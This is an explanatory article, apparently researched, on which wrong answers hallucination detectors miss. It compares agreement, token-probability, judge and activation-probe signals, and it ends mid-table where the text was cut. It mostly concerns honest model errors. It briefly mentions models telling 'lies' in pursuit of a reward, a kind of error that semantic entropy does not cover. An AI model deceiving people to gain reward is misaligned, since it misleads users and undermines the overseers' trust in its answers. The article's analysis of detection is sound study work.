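# Blind Spots in Hallucination Detection: Which Model Errors Detectors Miss, and Why

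## What hallucination detectors read, and what a blind spot is

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. This procedure does not check the text against the world, and models regularly produce wrong or unsupported statements that read as fluently as correct ones. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Hallucination detection tries to estimate whether an answer is wrong, usually when the model produces it and without a reference answer. Companies want this because their models produce more answers than human reviewers could read. A detector can send doubtful answers to a person or withhold them.

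Hallucination detectors measure signals, which are quantities that tend to differ between right and wrong answers. A detector misses a wrong answer when the answer's signals look the same as those of right answers, so the errors it misses depend on which signals it measures.

### One question, five answers

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia five times over, with random sampling. The first reply, the one the user gets, is "Sydney". The other four are "It's Sydney", "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Canberra". Only the last is right. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

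Agreement between the replies is the easiest signal to calculate by hand. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) describe several versions in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. The crudest is the exact match rate, which is the share of the other replies that match the first reply word for word. Here that is one in four, or 0.25. This understates the agreement, because "It's Sydney" is the same answer in different words.

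Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a remedy, semantic entropy. Their method samples several replies, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. A smaller language model does the grouping. It compares replies in both directions, and two of them share a group if, given the question, each implies the other. The entropy is then

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

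where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability that a reply falls in group c. The Sydney group holds three of the five replies and the other two cities hold one each, so the semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2), about 0.95 with natural logarithms. Counting "It's Sydney" as a separate answer would have given 1.33. Five replies with one meaning score 0, and five with five meanings score 1.61. In Kuhn and colleagues' own illustration a model answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10%, and grouping cuts the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. Their version weights each reply by the probability the model assigned to it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a "discrete" version that simply counts replies, as in the Sydney sum, and found that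 it did about as well.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the idea of agreement to longer text. They had GPT-3 write short biographies, sampled 20 more versions of each, and scored every sentence by how far the other versions contradicted or failed to support it. They assumed that the versions would agree on facts the model had learned well and differ on those it had invented. On 1,908 hand-labelled sentences, the two best variants of the method detected false sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. They scored 92.5 and 93.4 on a precision-recall measure, compared with at most 87.5 for token probabilities and 73.0 for guessing.

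A detector that uses token probability needs only the first reply. If a model writes "Sydney" as two tokens, "Syd" with probability 0.6 and "ney" with probability 0.99, the detector can use the average negative log-probability (0.26), its exponential, known as perplexity (1.30), or the negative log-probability of the least likely token (0.51). Manakul and colleagues illustrate the rationale with two prompts. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability may spread over many professions, and whichever one the model draws is likely to be false. One weakness of these probabilities is that they depend on wording. A model split between "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" shows low token probabilities even though both answers name the same city.

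A judge is a language model that receives the question and the reply and rates whether the reply is correct. One template that Bouchard and Chauhan describe scores a reply 0 for "incorrect", 0.5 for "uncertain" and 1 for "correct". The judge can be a separate model or the one that wrote the answer, and its accuracy depends on what it has learned. If it has learned the same misconception about Australia that produced the answer "Sydney", it gives that answer a 1 instead of a 0.

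The last family reads the model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers compute while producing each token. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, averages these lists over the answer's tokens by default. A probe, a small classifier, then turns the averaged list into a score. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights must first be fitted on answers already marked right or wrong, so we can't work out a probe score for the Sydney reply on paper.

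### Access and cost

Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access to the model they require. Black-box methods need only the text, gray-box methods need token probabilities, and white-box methods need activations or other internal quantities. These labels are not standard. Bouchard and Chauhan, for instance, call token-probability methods white-box. They also point out that many commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities. Normally, only someone who runs the model can access its activations.

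Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with downloadable weights, for up to 100 answers on a single GPU. The table gives one or two examples from each family.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra generations per answer | Time for up to 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | Text; token probabilities for the original semantic entropy | 5 | 444 s (semantic entropy), 441 s (SelfCheckGPT with an inference model) |
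| Token probability | Token probabilities | 0 | 4.5 s (perplexity) |
| Judge | Text; token probabilities in the version timed | 1 | 174 s (the model grades its own answer) |
| Probe on activations | Activations, plus labelled answers for training | 0 | 4.6 s (a supervised probe called SAPLMA) |

The times would differ on other hardware, but the gap of roughly a hundred to one arises because sampling generates the answer again several times. *HALT* (2026) makes the same comparison between its own detector, which uses token probabilities already produced with the original answer, and SelfCheckGPT, which needs 20 extra generations and a second model. Once trained, probes add very little computing time. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), they took between 0.15 and 5.62 milliseconds per answer when run in batches, while generating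 the answer took more than four seconds. Most of the tokens a judge uses are input. *HalluJudge* (2026), a system that checks AI-written comments on program code, used about 2,800 to 3,300 input tokens and fewer than 90 output tokens per assessment.

### From a score to a flag

Each of these signals produces a number, and someone has to choose a threshold, the cut-off at which that number counts as a warning. For example, a detector meant to give wrong answers higher scores might score four wrong answers at 0.55, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, and five correct answers at 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags one wrong answer and no correct ones. Its recall, the share of wrong answers that it flags, is 25%, and its false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that it flags, is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 20%.

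The usual headline figure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. The nine answers make 20 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, and the wrong answer scores higher in 19 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the same detector still misses three of the four errors.

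Calibration is another separate property. Scores are calibrated if they match the frequency of errors, so about 30% of the answers that score 0.3 should be wrong. The nine scores average 0.24, but 44% of the answers are wrong, so the scores are too low on average. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.95 because the order would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would then flag nothing.

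This also happens with real detectors, such as LASTED, which detects AI-generated images. On the "Expert" images in the *REALIS* (2026) test dataset, its AUROC is 0.81, but its recall at the default threshold of 0.5 is 12% because almost all images, real and generated, score below 0.5. A lower threshold would help there, but it helps much less where the scores of good and bad outputs overlap. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) examines chains of reasoning in which each step is sound but the steps together do not support the conclusion. With thresholds set to allow about 5% false alarms, every detector that checked the chain as a whole missed more than half of these cases.

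The share of flagged answers that are actually wrong also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test set. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a detector based on activations has an AUROC of 0.693, and at one threshold it flags 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of correct ones. Of the answers it flags, 85.2% are wrong, in a test set with three wrong answers for every correct one. If the proportions were reversed, only about 39% of the flagged answers would be wrong at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

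Published AUROCs for the sampling methods need to be read with similar care. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step and 0.687 for a simple classifier on activations. In the newer comparison by Li and colleagues, on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy averages only 0.625, against 0.737 for SelfCheckGPT with an inference model, 0.760 for perplexity and 0.820 for the best detector based on activations. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues drew five samples where Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, and they fitted supervised probes on examples from the same datasets as the test questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the classifier on activations did worse when it was trained on questions from other datasets.

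### "Confabulation" and its opposite meanings

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes the wrong one (G12D). They explicitly exclude errors learned from bad training data (such as common misconceptions), "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. A model can repeat such errors every time, and then the entropy is low. Manakul and colleagues don't list excluded errors, but their premise also leaves out errors that recur. The limits they state are that their passages were mostly about individuals, that one sentence can mix true and false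 claims, and that their best variant is computationally heavy.

The Oxford-led study *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense to Farquhar and colleagues, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Kim and colleagues asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. They call an initially wrong answer a confabulation if no condition produces the correct answer or makes the model express doubt. If any condition produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". Farquhar and colleagues used the sotorasib case to illustrate confabulation, but under Kim and colleagues' definitions it would be a semantic illusion whenever the first sampled answer is wrong and a later one is right.

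Their scheme puts expressed uncertainty in a separate class and does not count it as hallucination. This choice greatly affects the results. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations among wrong answers fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of expressed uncertainty rose by nearly as much. The labels also depend on the number of paraphrases tried, since an extra one can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but not the reverse. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) keeps the older sense but narrows it to errors that vary between samples and also have low token probability.

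Plainer terms avoid the clash. Two of the examples come from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026), which sampled three answers to each question.

- A **repeated error** is a wrong answer that recurs when the same prompt is sampled again. Asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered "baseball" all three times. The correct answer is football.
- A **varying error** is one in which repeated samples give different wrong answers. Asked who composed "The Mission", a model produced "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors", and never Ennio Morricone.
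- A **persistent error** is one that no tested rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting corrects.

Persistent and repeated errors overlap but are not the same. The error on the question about "The Mission" would be persistent if no rewording ever produced Morricone, even if the model gave different wrong names. A model might also answer "baseball" a hundred times under one wording and "football" under another.

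### What a blind spot is

If all five replies in the Australian example were "Sydney", with every token at a probability near 0.99, semantic entropy would be 0 and perplexity would be close to 1. Five replies of "Canberra", the correct answer, with the same token probabilities would give the same values. A detector that uses only these two signals therefore can't distinguish the wrong answer from the right one at any threshold.

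A blind spot is a class of errors that a stated set of signals cannot separate from correct answers. It is defined relative to those signals because one detector can miss an error that is obvious to another. Chauhan therefore assigns blind spots by detector family. Agreement between samples misses wrong answers that recur, and token probability misses wrong answers that the model rated as likely. An error with both properties is left to a judge that does not share the misconception.

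A missing feature, by contrast, is a feasible measurement that would reveal the error but that the detector does not use. For a detector that uses only agreement and token probability, the five Sydneys lie in a blind spot, and a well-informed judge is the missing feature. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI systems in general. Blindness is "structural" when no function of the available signals can tell a failing system from a healthy one, and "incidental" when such a function exists but nobody has deployed it. The remedy for incidental blindness is to deploy a known monitor, while structural blindness requires a new kind of measurement, such as human ratings that the system does not yet collect.

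## Errors that repeat when the model is asked again

Semantic entropy does not catch mistakes that a model makes consistently, as Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024). Two studies from 2026 examine how common such mistakes are and whether another signal catches them. Both ask models again and sort the errors by whether they recur. Darshan and colleagues repeated the same prompt with new random seeds. Kim and colleagues also changed the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings.

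### The same prompt, three times

Darshan and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write from left to right, while LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B are diffusion models, which fill in the words of an answer in no fixed order. Each model answered between 200 and 1,050 questions from each of three factual question sets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA). It answered each question three times, with only the random seed changing. A question counts as an error only if none of the three answers contains the reference answer.

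The researchers then extracted a short answer from each response and compared the short answers word by word. Two of them match if the words they share make up at least half of all the distinct words in the pair, so "Los Angeles" matches "Los Angeles, California" but not "Hollywood". Matching answers form a group, and the sorting depends on the size of the largest group:

θ = (answers in the largest group) / 3

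With three answers, θ can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Darshan and colleagues call an error a "Ghost" if θ is above one half, meaning that at least two of the three answers match, and "Flickering" if all three differ. These terms correspond to repeated and varying errors, with a lenient standard for repetition. Asked which city produces the Oscar statuettes, Dream answered "Hollywood", "Los Angeles" and "Los Angeles". The reference answer is Chicago, and this counts as a repeated error. So does a case in which Llama replied three times that there are several St George's Cathedrals and it could not tell which one the question meant. Few people would call that a hallucination, but such cases seem to be rare. Among the errors that LLaDA and Dream share, repeated refusals make up at most 2.2% for either model.

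By this standard, three models repeat most of their errors: 65–77% for LLaDA, 59–77% for Qwen and 62–67% for Llama, depending on the dataset. Dream repeats only 16–30%.

The first signal tested was disagreement, the share of the three pairs of short answers that do not match. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for varying errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated ones. Within each combination, it was 0.35 to 0.46 higher for varying errors than for repeated ones.

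### Why the gap is partly circular

Much of that gap follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. None of the three pairs of answers disagree if all three answers match, two disagree if only two answers match, and all three disagree if none match. Every varying error therefore gets the highest possible disagreement score by definition, while no repeated error does. A correctly answered question can tie with a varying error but never outrank it, so the AUROC for varying errors could not have fallen below 0.5. It approaches 1 when few correctly answered questions have three different answers. The correlation between θ and disagreement ranges from −0.94 to −1.00, so the two are nearly the same measurement.

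The lowest figure, 0.34, has a similar cause. On HotpotQA, Dream's repeated errors agree with each other more than its correct answers do. The sorting selected those errors because they agreed, while the "correct" questions include some with one right answer and two different wrong ones. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the raw gap as a description of agreement-based detection, not as independent evidence.

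To get independent evidence, they kept the groups fixed and changed the measurement to two new signals that do not use the extracted short answers or their groups. Lexical dispersion is the share of content words that two full responses do not have in common, averaged over pairs of responses. Semantic dispersion uses a small embedding model to turn each full response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and averages the distance between the lists. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 for lexical dispersion and to between 0.08 and 0.26 for semantic dispersion, but it stayed positive in all twelve combinations, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, the gap fell from 0.457 to 0.126 with lexical dispersion and 0.142 with semantic dispersion, a drop of roughly 70%.

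Both signals still come from the same three responses used to group the errors. If a model happens to give three similar responses to a question it usually answers in many ways, that chance similarity affects both the grouping and the score. To avoid this, Darshan and colleagues drew 18 responses from LLaDA for each of 50 questions per dataset, using nine to group the errors and the other nine to measure dispersion, and repeated this over 50 random splits. The average lexical and semantic gaps were 0.306 and 0.288 on TriviaQA and 0.135 and 0.078 on HotpotQA, and were positive in every split. On PopQA they were only 0.065 and 0.019, and the semantic gap was positive in just 76% of splits. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the PopQA result is a reason not to assume that every dataset will show the gap.

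The proportion of repeated errors is less certain than the gap. When the researchers regrouped the answers by meaning, using the two-way implication rule from semantic entropy, between 15% and 47% of errors changed groups, and LLaDA's share of repeated errors on PopQA dropped from 65% to 20%. But the lexical and semantic gaps stayed positive in all twelve combinations. The labels also depended on the number of samples. Only about 79% of errors kept the same label when the researchers sorted them by 18 responses instead of three.

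A repeated "error" could also be a correct answer that the word matching failed to recognise, in which case detectors would miss it because there was no error to detect. An automated recheck of LLaDA's 1,214 repeated errors found that only six were correct answers.

Another way around the circularity is to sort all answers, right and wrong, by agreement and then count the errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, did this with 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. In those cases the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% over all cases, so strong agreement was only a weak sign that the answer was right. It was somewhat more informative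 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was wrong 36% of the time when its answers agreed strongly and 48% overall.

Participants wrote their own prompts, and GPT-4.1 repeated many of its errors across them. On 28% of the questions, every participant who had the question got the same pattern of strong agreement and mostly wrong answers, though on average only two or three people shared a question. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem. Each question has only three wrong options to agree on, and when Ding shuffled the options, part of the agreement depended on their position. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

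### Evidence from a single answer

The strictest test in Darshan and colleagues' study examines how a diffusion model produces a single answer, instead of comparing answers. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for LLaDA. The answer starts as a row of masks, which are placeholders for tokens. At each step, the model predicts all the masked tokens at once. In the usual setting, it keeps the most probable predictions and masks the rest again, until no masks remain. Darshan and colleagues used 128 steps. Each answer leaves a record, often called a denoising trajectory, of when the model settled each token and how its confidence changed up to that point.

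Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, examined which part of this record helps identify errors. At each step, they split the tokens into those still masked, those being revealed and those already revealed, and measured the entropy of the model's predictions for each group. The entropy of tokens being revealed best distinguished wrong answers from right ones. Already revealed tokens were much less useful, because little uncertainty remains about them whether the answer is right or wrong. The difference between wrong and right answers was small during the early steps and widened sharply near the end.

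Darshan and colleagues summarised each answer's record in 21 numbers, including how early the model settled the answer's tokens, how confident it was before and when it settled them, and how suddenly its confidence rose. They trained a simple classifier on answers already marked right or wrong and tested it on questions not used in training. The classifier had no information about the other samples. Its AUROC on repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79, well above the results from measuring disagreement between short answers.

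| Signal | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between short answers | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Lexical dispersion of full responses | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Semantic dispersion of full responses | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 | 0.08–0.26 |
| Denoising trajectory of one answer (LLaDA and Dream only) | 0.60–0.79 | 0.64–0.89 | 0.04–0.16 |

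Repeated errors remained harder to detect than varying ones. On LLaDA, the gap was 0.106 on TriviaQA, 0.123 on HotpotQA and 0.092 on PopQA, all statistically significant. On Dream, with 200 questions per dataset, the gaps were 0.035, 0.072 and 0.163, and only the PopQA gap was significant. The score doesn't use the other samples, so the circularity that inflated the raw gap can't explain these results.

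LLaDA's average confidence while writing was almost the same for correct TriviaQA answers (0.951) as for wrong ones (0.950), and as a detector it had an AUROC of 0.502, which is about chance. The classifier drew on the same record but also used the timing and the changes in confidence, which held information about errors that the average missed.

### What an overall AUROC hides

Most published results give one AUROC for all errors together. This figure is an average of the AUROCs for the different kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. If W and C are the scores of a random wrong answer and a random correct one, and ties count as half,

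AUROC = P(W > C) + ½ P(W = C)

To choose a wrong answer at random, we can first choose a kind of error, with probability equal to its share of all errors, and then choose an answer of that kind. If a share π of the errors are repeated and the rest are varying, then

AUROC = π × AUROC(repeated) + (1 − π) × AUROC(varying)

The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs on repeated and varying errors, weighted by each kind's share of the errors, provided both are compared with the same set of correct answers. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77.4% of errors are repeated, and disagreement has an AUROC of 0.506 on them and 0.963 on the varying ones. The weighted average is 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.392 + 0.218, or about 0.61, which matches the overall figure that Darshan and colleagues report. That figure alone doesn't show that disagreement is excellent at detecting about a quarter of the errors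 and no better than guessing on the rest.

The average is also misleading for Dream on the same dataset. Repeated errors make up 30.3% of Dream's errors, and disagreement detects them with an AUROC of 0.511, compared with 0.881 for varying errors. The weighted average is 0.77. Dream's average is much higher than LLaDA's only because a smaller share of its errors repeat. Disagreement is about as useless on Dream's repeated errors as on LLaDA's, and noticeably worse on its varying ones.

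The share of errors that repeat depends on the model. LLaDA was asked all 600 of Dream's questions, and both models got 347 of them wrong. On 181 of those, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's wrong answers varied, and the reverse happened on 17. Both models repeated their errors on 67. For example, when asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered "Bleak House" three times, while Dream answered "Tale of Our Time", "Bleak House" and "Dombey".

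The popularity of a question's subject did not explain which PopQA errors repeat. We also don't know how much of the difference between models comes from what they learned and how much from how the researchers sampled them. The researchers used one sampling configuration per model, and the scripts for the two diffusion models have no temperature setting to match. A sampler that adds more randomness would turn some repeated errors into varying ones without changing the model's knowledge. Either way, knowing which questions a detector fails on for one model would help little in predicting its failures on another.

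### Changing the question as well

A model that repeats an error under one wording may answer correctly under another. Kim and colleagues tested for this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. In a method they call re-elicitation, they asked each question under 450 combinations of 30 paraphrases that gave no hints, three instructions to answer briefly, and five sampling settings. They call a wrong answer a semantic illusion if any combination corrects it. If none does, they call it expressed uncertainty when at least one response expresses doubt, and a confabulation when the model always states the error as fact.

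Rephrasing the question can correct a semantic illusion, but often only a small share of paraphrases get a correct answer. For the median question with this label, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama answered 13%.

Kim and colleagues labelled the errors a second time after adding a fourth instruction telling the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They then compared the labels with the output of 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of these estimate uncertainty, for example from agreement between samples, attention patterns or the model's stated confidence. The other seven include methods that supply outside knowledge or change how the model picks its next token. The table shows the results for the seven uncertainty-based methods, with the standard deviation across methods after the ±.

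| Label | Share of wrong answers, without permission to say "I don't know" | Share, with permission | Missed, without permission | Missed, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent, always stated as fact | 36% | 4% | 34.2% ± 25.6 | 50.4% ± 33.5 |
| Correctable by re-asking | 62% | 64% | 35.6% ± 24.7 | 35.9% ± 24.9 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 22.9% ± 21.4 | 30.8% ± 23.0 |

The miss rate for persistent errors rose from 34.2% to 50.4% when the model was allowed to express doubt because the extra instruction changed which errors counted as persistent. It did not make detection harder, since the 14 methods were given only the original question. Most of the errors that had counted as persistent moved to expressed uncertainty, leaving the few that the model asserts even when invited to decline. The figures fit this explanation, since the shares and miss rates imply that the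 errors that left the persistent class had a miss rate of about 32%, close to the 30.8% in the class that most of them joined.

The small group of persistent errors that remains seems harder to detect, but the evidence is weak. The methods missed persistent errors 14.5 percentage points more often than correctable ones, but the average for persistent errors has a standard error of roughly 13 points, because it comes from only seven methods with a standard deviation of 33.5 points. Comparing the two kinds of error within each method might give a clearer answer. Persistent errors are also a small share of what the detectors miss. When the model is allowed to say "I don't know", missed persistent errors make up about 2% of all wrong answers, and missed correctable errors about 23%.

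### Two averages over different methods

Kim and colleagues report that, without that permission, detection across all the methods was 6% lower for persistent errors than for correctable ones. The seven uncertainty-based methods, however, detected persistent errors slightly more often, missing 34.2% of them compared with 35.6% of correctable errors. The overall shortfall must therefore come from the methods that do not estimate uncertainty. If the 6% means percentage points and all 14 methods count equally, those other seven detected persistent errors about 13 points less often than correctable ones.

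The uncertainty-based methods may have done comparatively well here because, when a model isn't told it can decline to answer, the persistent class includes many questions that it answers despite being unsure. On these questions, its samples may vary, or its activations may differ from those behind a well-known fact, and the methods can detect such differences. The scores are consistent with this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the methods gave persistent errors an average hallucination score of 0.54 before the relabelling. The persistent errors that remained afterwards averaged 0.42, the same as correctable errors.

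Detection also depended on the kind of uncertainty signal. Methods based on the model's stated confidence were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting persistent errors, which by definition contain no statement of uncertainty. Internal-state signals, which Kim and colleagues call latent, detected persistent errors better than the other uncertainty signals did. They also detected persistent errors better than correctable ones, regardless of how many paraphrases were used to label the errors. Agreement between samples was most useful for correctable errors, where it led to the most successful corrections. The comparison covered two methods for stated confidence, four for internal states and three for agreement, with two methods belonging to more than one group. The ranking could easily change with a different selection of methods.

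In the study, uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of correctable errors and 3.9% of persistent ones. This comparison raises the circularity problem again, because a persistent error is one that no tested prompt corrects, so a method that rewords the prompt should fail on it almost by definition. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the paraphrases or the labels, and that the difference also appears for methods that don't reword anything. The definition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors.

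### Are these errors undetectable?

Repeated errors are close to a blind spot for detectors that measure agreement between short answers. Ranking answers by their disagreement does not separate these errors from correct answers, although a more complicated rule might. Darshan and colleagues detected many of the same errors by adding other measurements. Their fullest detector for LLaDA combines the denoising record with agreement at each step and features of the question. With false alarms limited to 30%, it caught 58% of repeated errors on TriviaQA, 63% on HotpotQA and 84% on PopQA, compared with 92%, 85% and 94% of varying errors. A false-alarm rate of 30% would be too high for many uses, and the detector needs several generations per question.

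In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a much stricter definition of repetition. They counted an error as repeated only if 15 sampled answers and the model's most probable answer all had the same meaning. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. These figures are partly circular, for the same reason as Darshan and colleagues' raw gap. Probes avoid this circularity because they read the activations from a single answer. They scored 0.69 to 0.86 on repeated errors, and 0.79 to 0.93 when the researchers added a probe on a second model's activations. The paper's title therefore overstates how hard repeated errors are to detect when a detector can read activations.

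Kim and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, so their experiment can't show whether the methods usefully detect persistent errors. The methods missed about a third of these errors, but a method that flagged two thirds of all answers at random would do the same.

These results leave open the possibility that some individual errors look exactly like correct answers on every signal the researchers tried. An AUROC of 0.7 is an average, so a detector with that score could always catch some errors and always rate others as less likely to be wrong than correct answers. Showing that a whole class of errors is undetectable would require an argument that covers every possible rule using the given signals, and neither 2026 study attempts one.

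Repeated errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted repeated and varying errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, the weighted-average formula implies that the overall AUROC of agreement-based detectors will fall as models get larger, even if the detectors work as well as before on each kind of error.

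## Confident answers to unanswerable questions

An error can repeat across samples yet have a low token probability, or vary yet have a high one. The DECK study by Chauhan combines these two signals in a grid and predicts which detectors will miss the errors in each cell. It also reports that agreement between samples, token probability and judges all fail on questions that nobody can answer. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot of detectors that use only a model's output. Much of the failure in these experiments may come from how the study graded the replies and what it asked the judges.

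### Four kinds of wrong answer

The grid's two axes are consistency and token confidence. A threshold on each axis divides it into four cells, whose initials spell the study's name. The examples below are invented replies to the question about Australia's capital.

| Cell | Samples | Token confidence | Invented example | Signals expected to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Differ | High | "The capital of Australia is Sydney", then the same sentence with Melbourne, then with Perth; every token except the city is nearly certain | Consistency, judge |
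| Entrenched | Agree | High | "Sydney" five times, with probability 0.99 | Judge |
| Confabulation | Differ | Low | "Sydney", "Perth" and "Melbourne", each with probability 0.4 or less | Consistency, token probability, judge |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "That's Sydney", each wording with a low probability | Token probability, judge |

The last column follows from what each detector flags. A consistency detector flags answers whose samples disagree, so it catches Drift and Confabulation but misses Knotted and Entrenched. A token-probability detector flags improbable wording, so it catches Confabulation and Knotted but misses Drift and Entrenched. Since both miss Entrenched errors, only a judge is left to catch them. Chauhan recommends a judge from a different provider, which is less likely to have learned the same mistake.

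Chauhan treats the two axes as independent, but they nearly coincide for very short answers. If a model gives a one-token answer with probability p, each further sample repeats it with probability p. An answer with probability 0.4 would appear in all four further samples only about 2.6% of the time. Drift and Knotted errors mostly require answers with extra words, as in the examples. In the Drift example, if the city has probability 0.4 and the other five tokens each have probability 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.85.

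The confidence axis also measures different things in different experiments. In seven of the study's twelve combinations of model and dataset, it is a score called P(True). According to CVS Health's *P(True)*, a documentation page for the software that computed the scores, the model receives the question with its own answer and must classify the answer as true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "True", not the probability of the answer's own words. P(True) is therefore similar to a judge, although the study groups it with the token-probability signals.

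### Thresholds and complementarity

Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, HaluEval (which Chauhan treats as adversarial), PopQA (questions about entities of varying popularity) and SelfAware (unanswerable questions). Chauhan computed 15 scores for every answer. Six measured consistency over five samples, and five used token probabilities. The other four came from the model itself, the other two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all acting as judges. For each model and dataset, the score with the highest AUROC in each family represented that family.

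To turn scores into flags, Chauhan chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J:

J = recall − false-alarm rate

For Llama on TriviaQA, the best consistency score was the average probability that the samples do not contradict each other. With a threshold of 0.754, this score flagged 142 of the 205 wrong answers and 58 of the 295 correct ones, so J is 69.3% − 19.7%, or about 50 points. "High" and "low" are relative to such thresholds. For example, an answer in the same experiment needed a P(True) of at least 0.996 to count as confident.

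Chauhan then measured how often two detectors disagree about wrong answers, and called this complementarity:

C_H(A, B) = (wrong answers that only A flags + wrong answers that only B flags) / all wrong answers

Both detectors flagged 119 of Llama's 205 wrong answers on TriviaQA. The consistency detector alone flagged another 23 and P(True) alone flagged another 28, so the complementarity is 51/205, or 0.249. Neither detector flagged the remaining 35 (17%), which are the entrenched errors.

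Two detectors can have high complementarity without working well together. A coin flip would disagree with any detector on about half of the errors, for a score of 0.5. The study's highest value, 0.571, is between a token-probability score and a judge on Gemini's TriviaQA answers. Combining these two families raised AUROC from 0.658 for the judge alone to 0.693. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, their complementarity was only 0.244, but combining them raised AUROC by about as much, from 0.888 to 0.926.

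The conference-version abstract of *The DECK Taxonomy* recommends measuring complementarity before deployment to find out whether a judge alone leaves blind spots. The complementarity score is a poor guide to this because it adds the errors that only the judge missed to those that only the other detector missed, and it ignores false alarms.

### Two tests of the grid

When the consistency and token-probability detectors disagree about a wrong answer, the answer falls in Drift or Knotted by definition, because those are the cells where exactly one of the two detectors flags it. Chauhan acknowledges this and relies on disagreements with the judge, whose score isn't used to sort the answers.

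The sorting does, however, determine whether the consistency detector or the judge caught an error when they disagree about it. The consistency detector flags every answer in Drift and Confabulation and none in the other two cells. When the two disagree about an error, the judge missed it if it is in Drift or Confabulation and caught it if it is entrenched or knotted. The grid predicts that most disagreements will be about errors that only the judge caught. The table shows the five combinations for which Chauhan describes the pattern on answerable questions.

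| Model and dataset | Share of errors on which consistency and the judge disagree | Where these errors fall | Which detector caught most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
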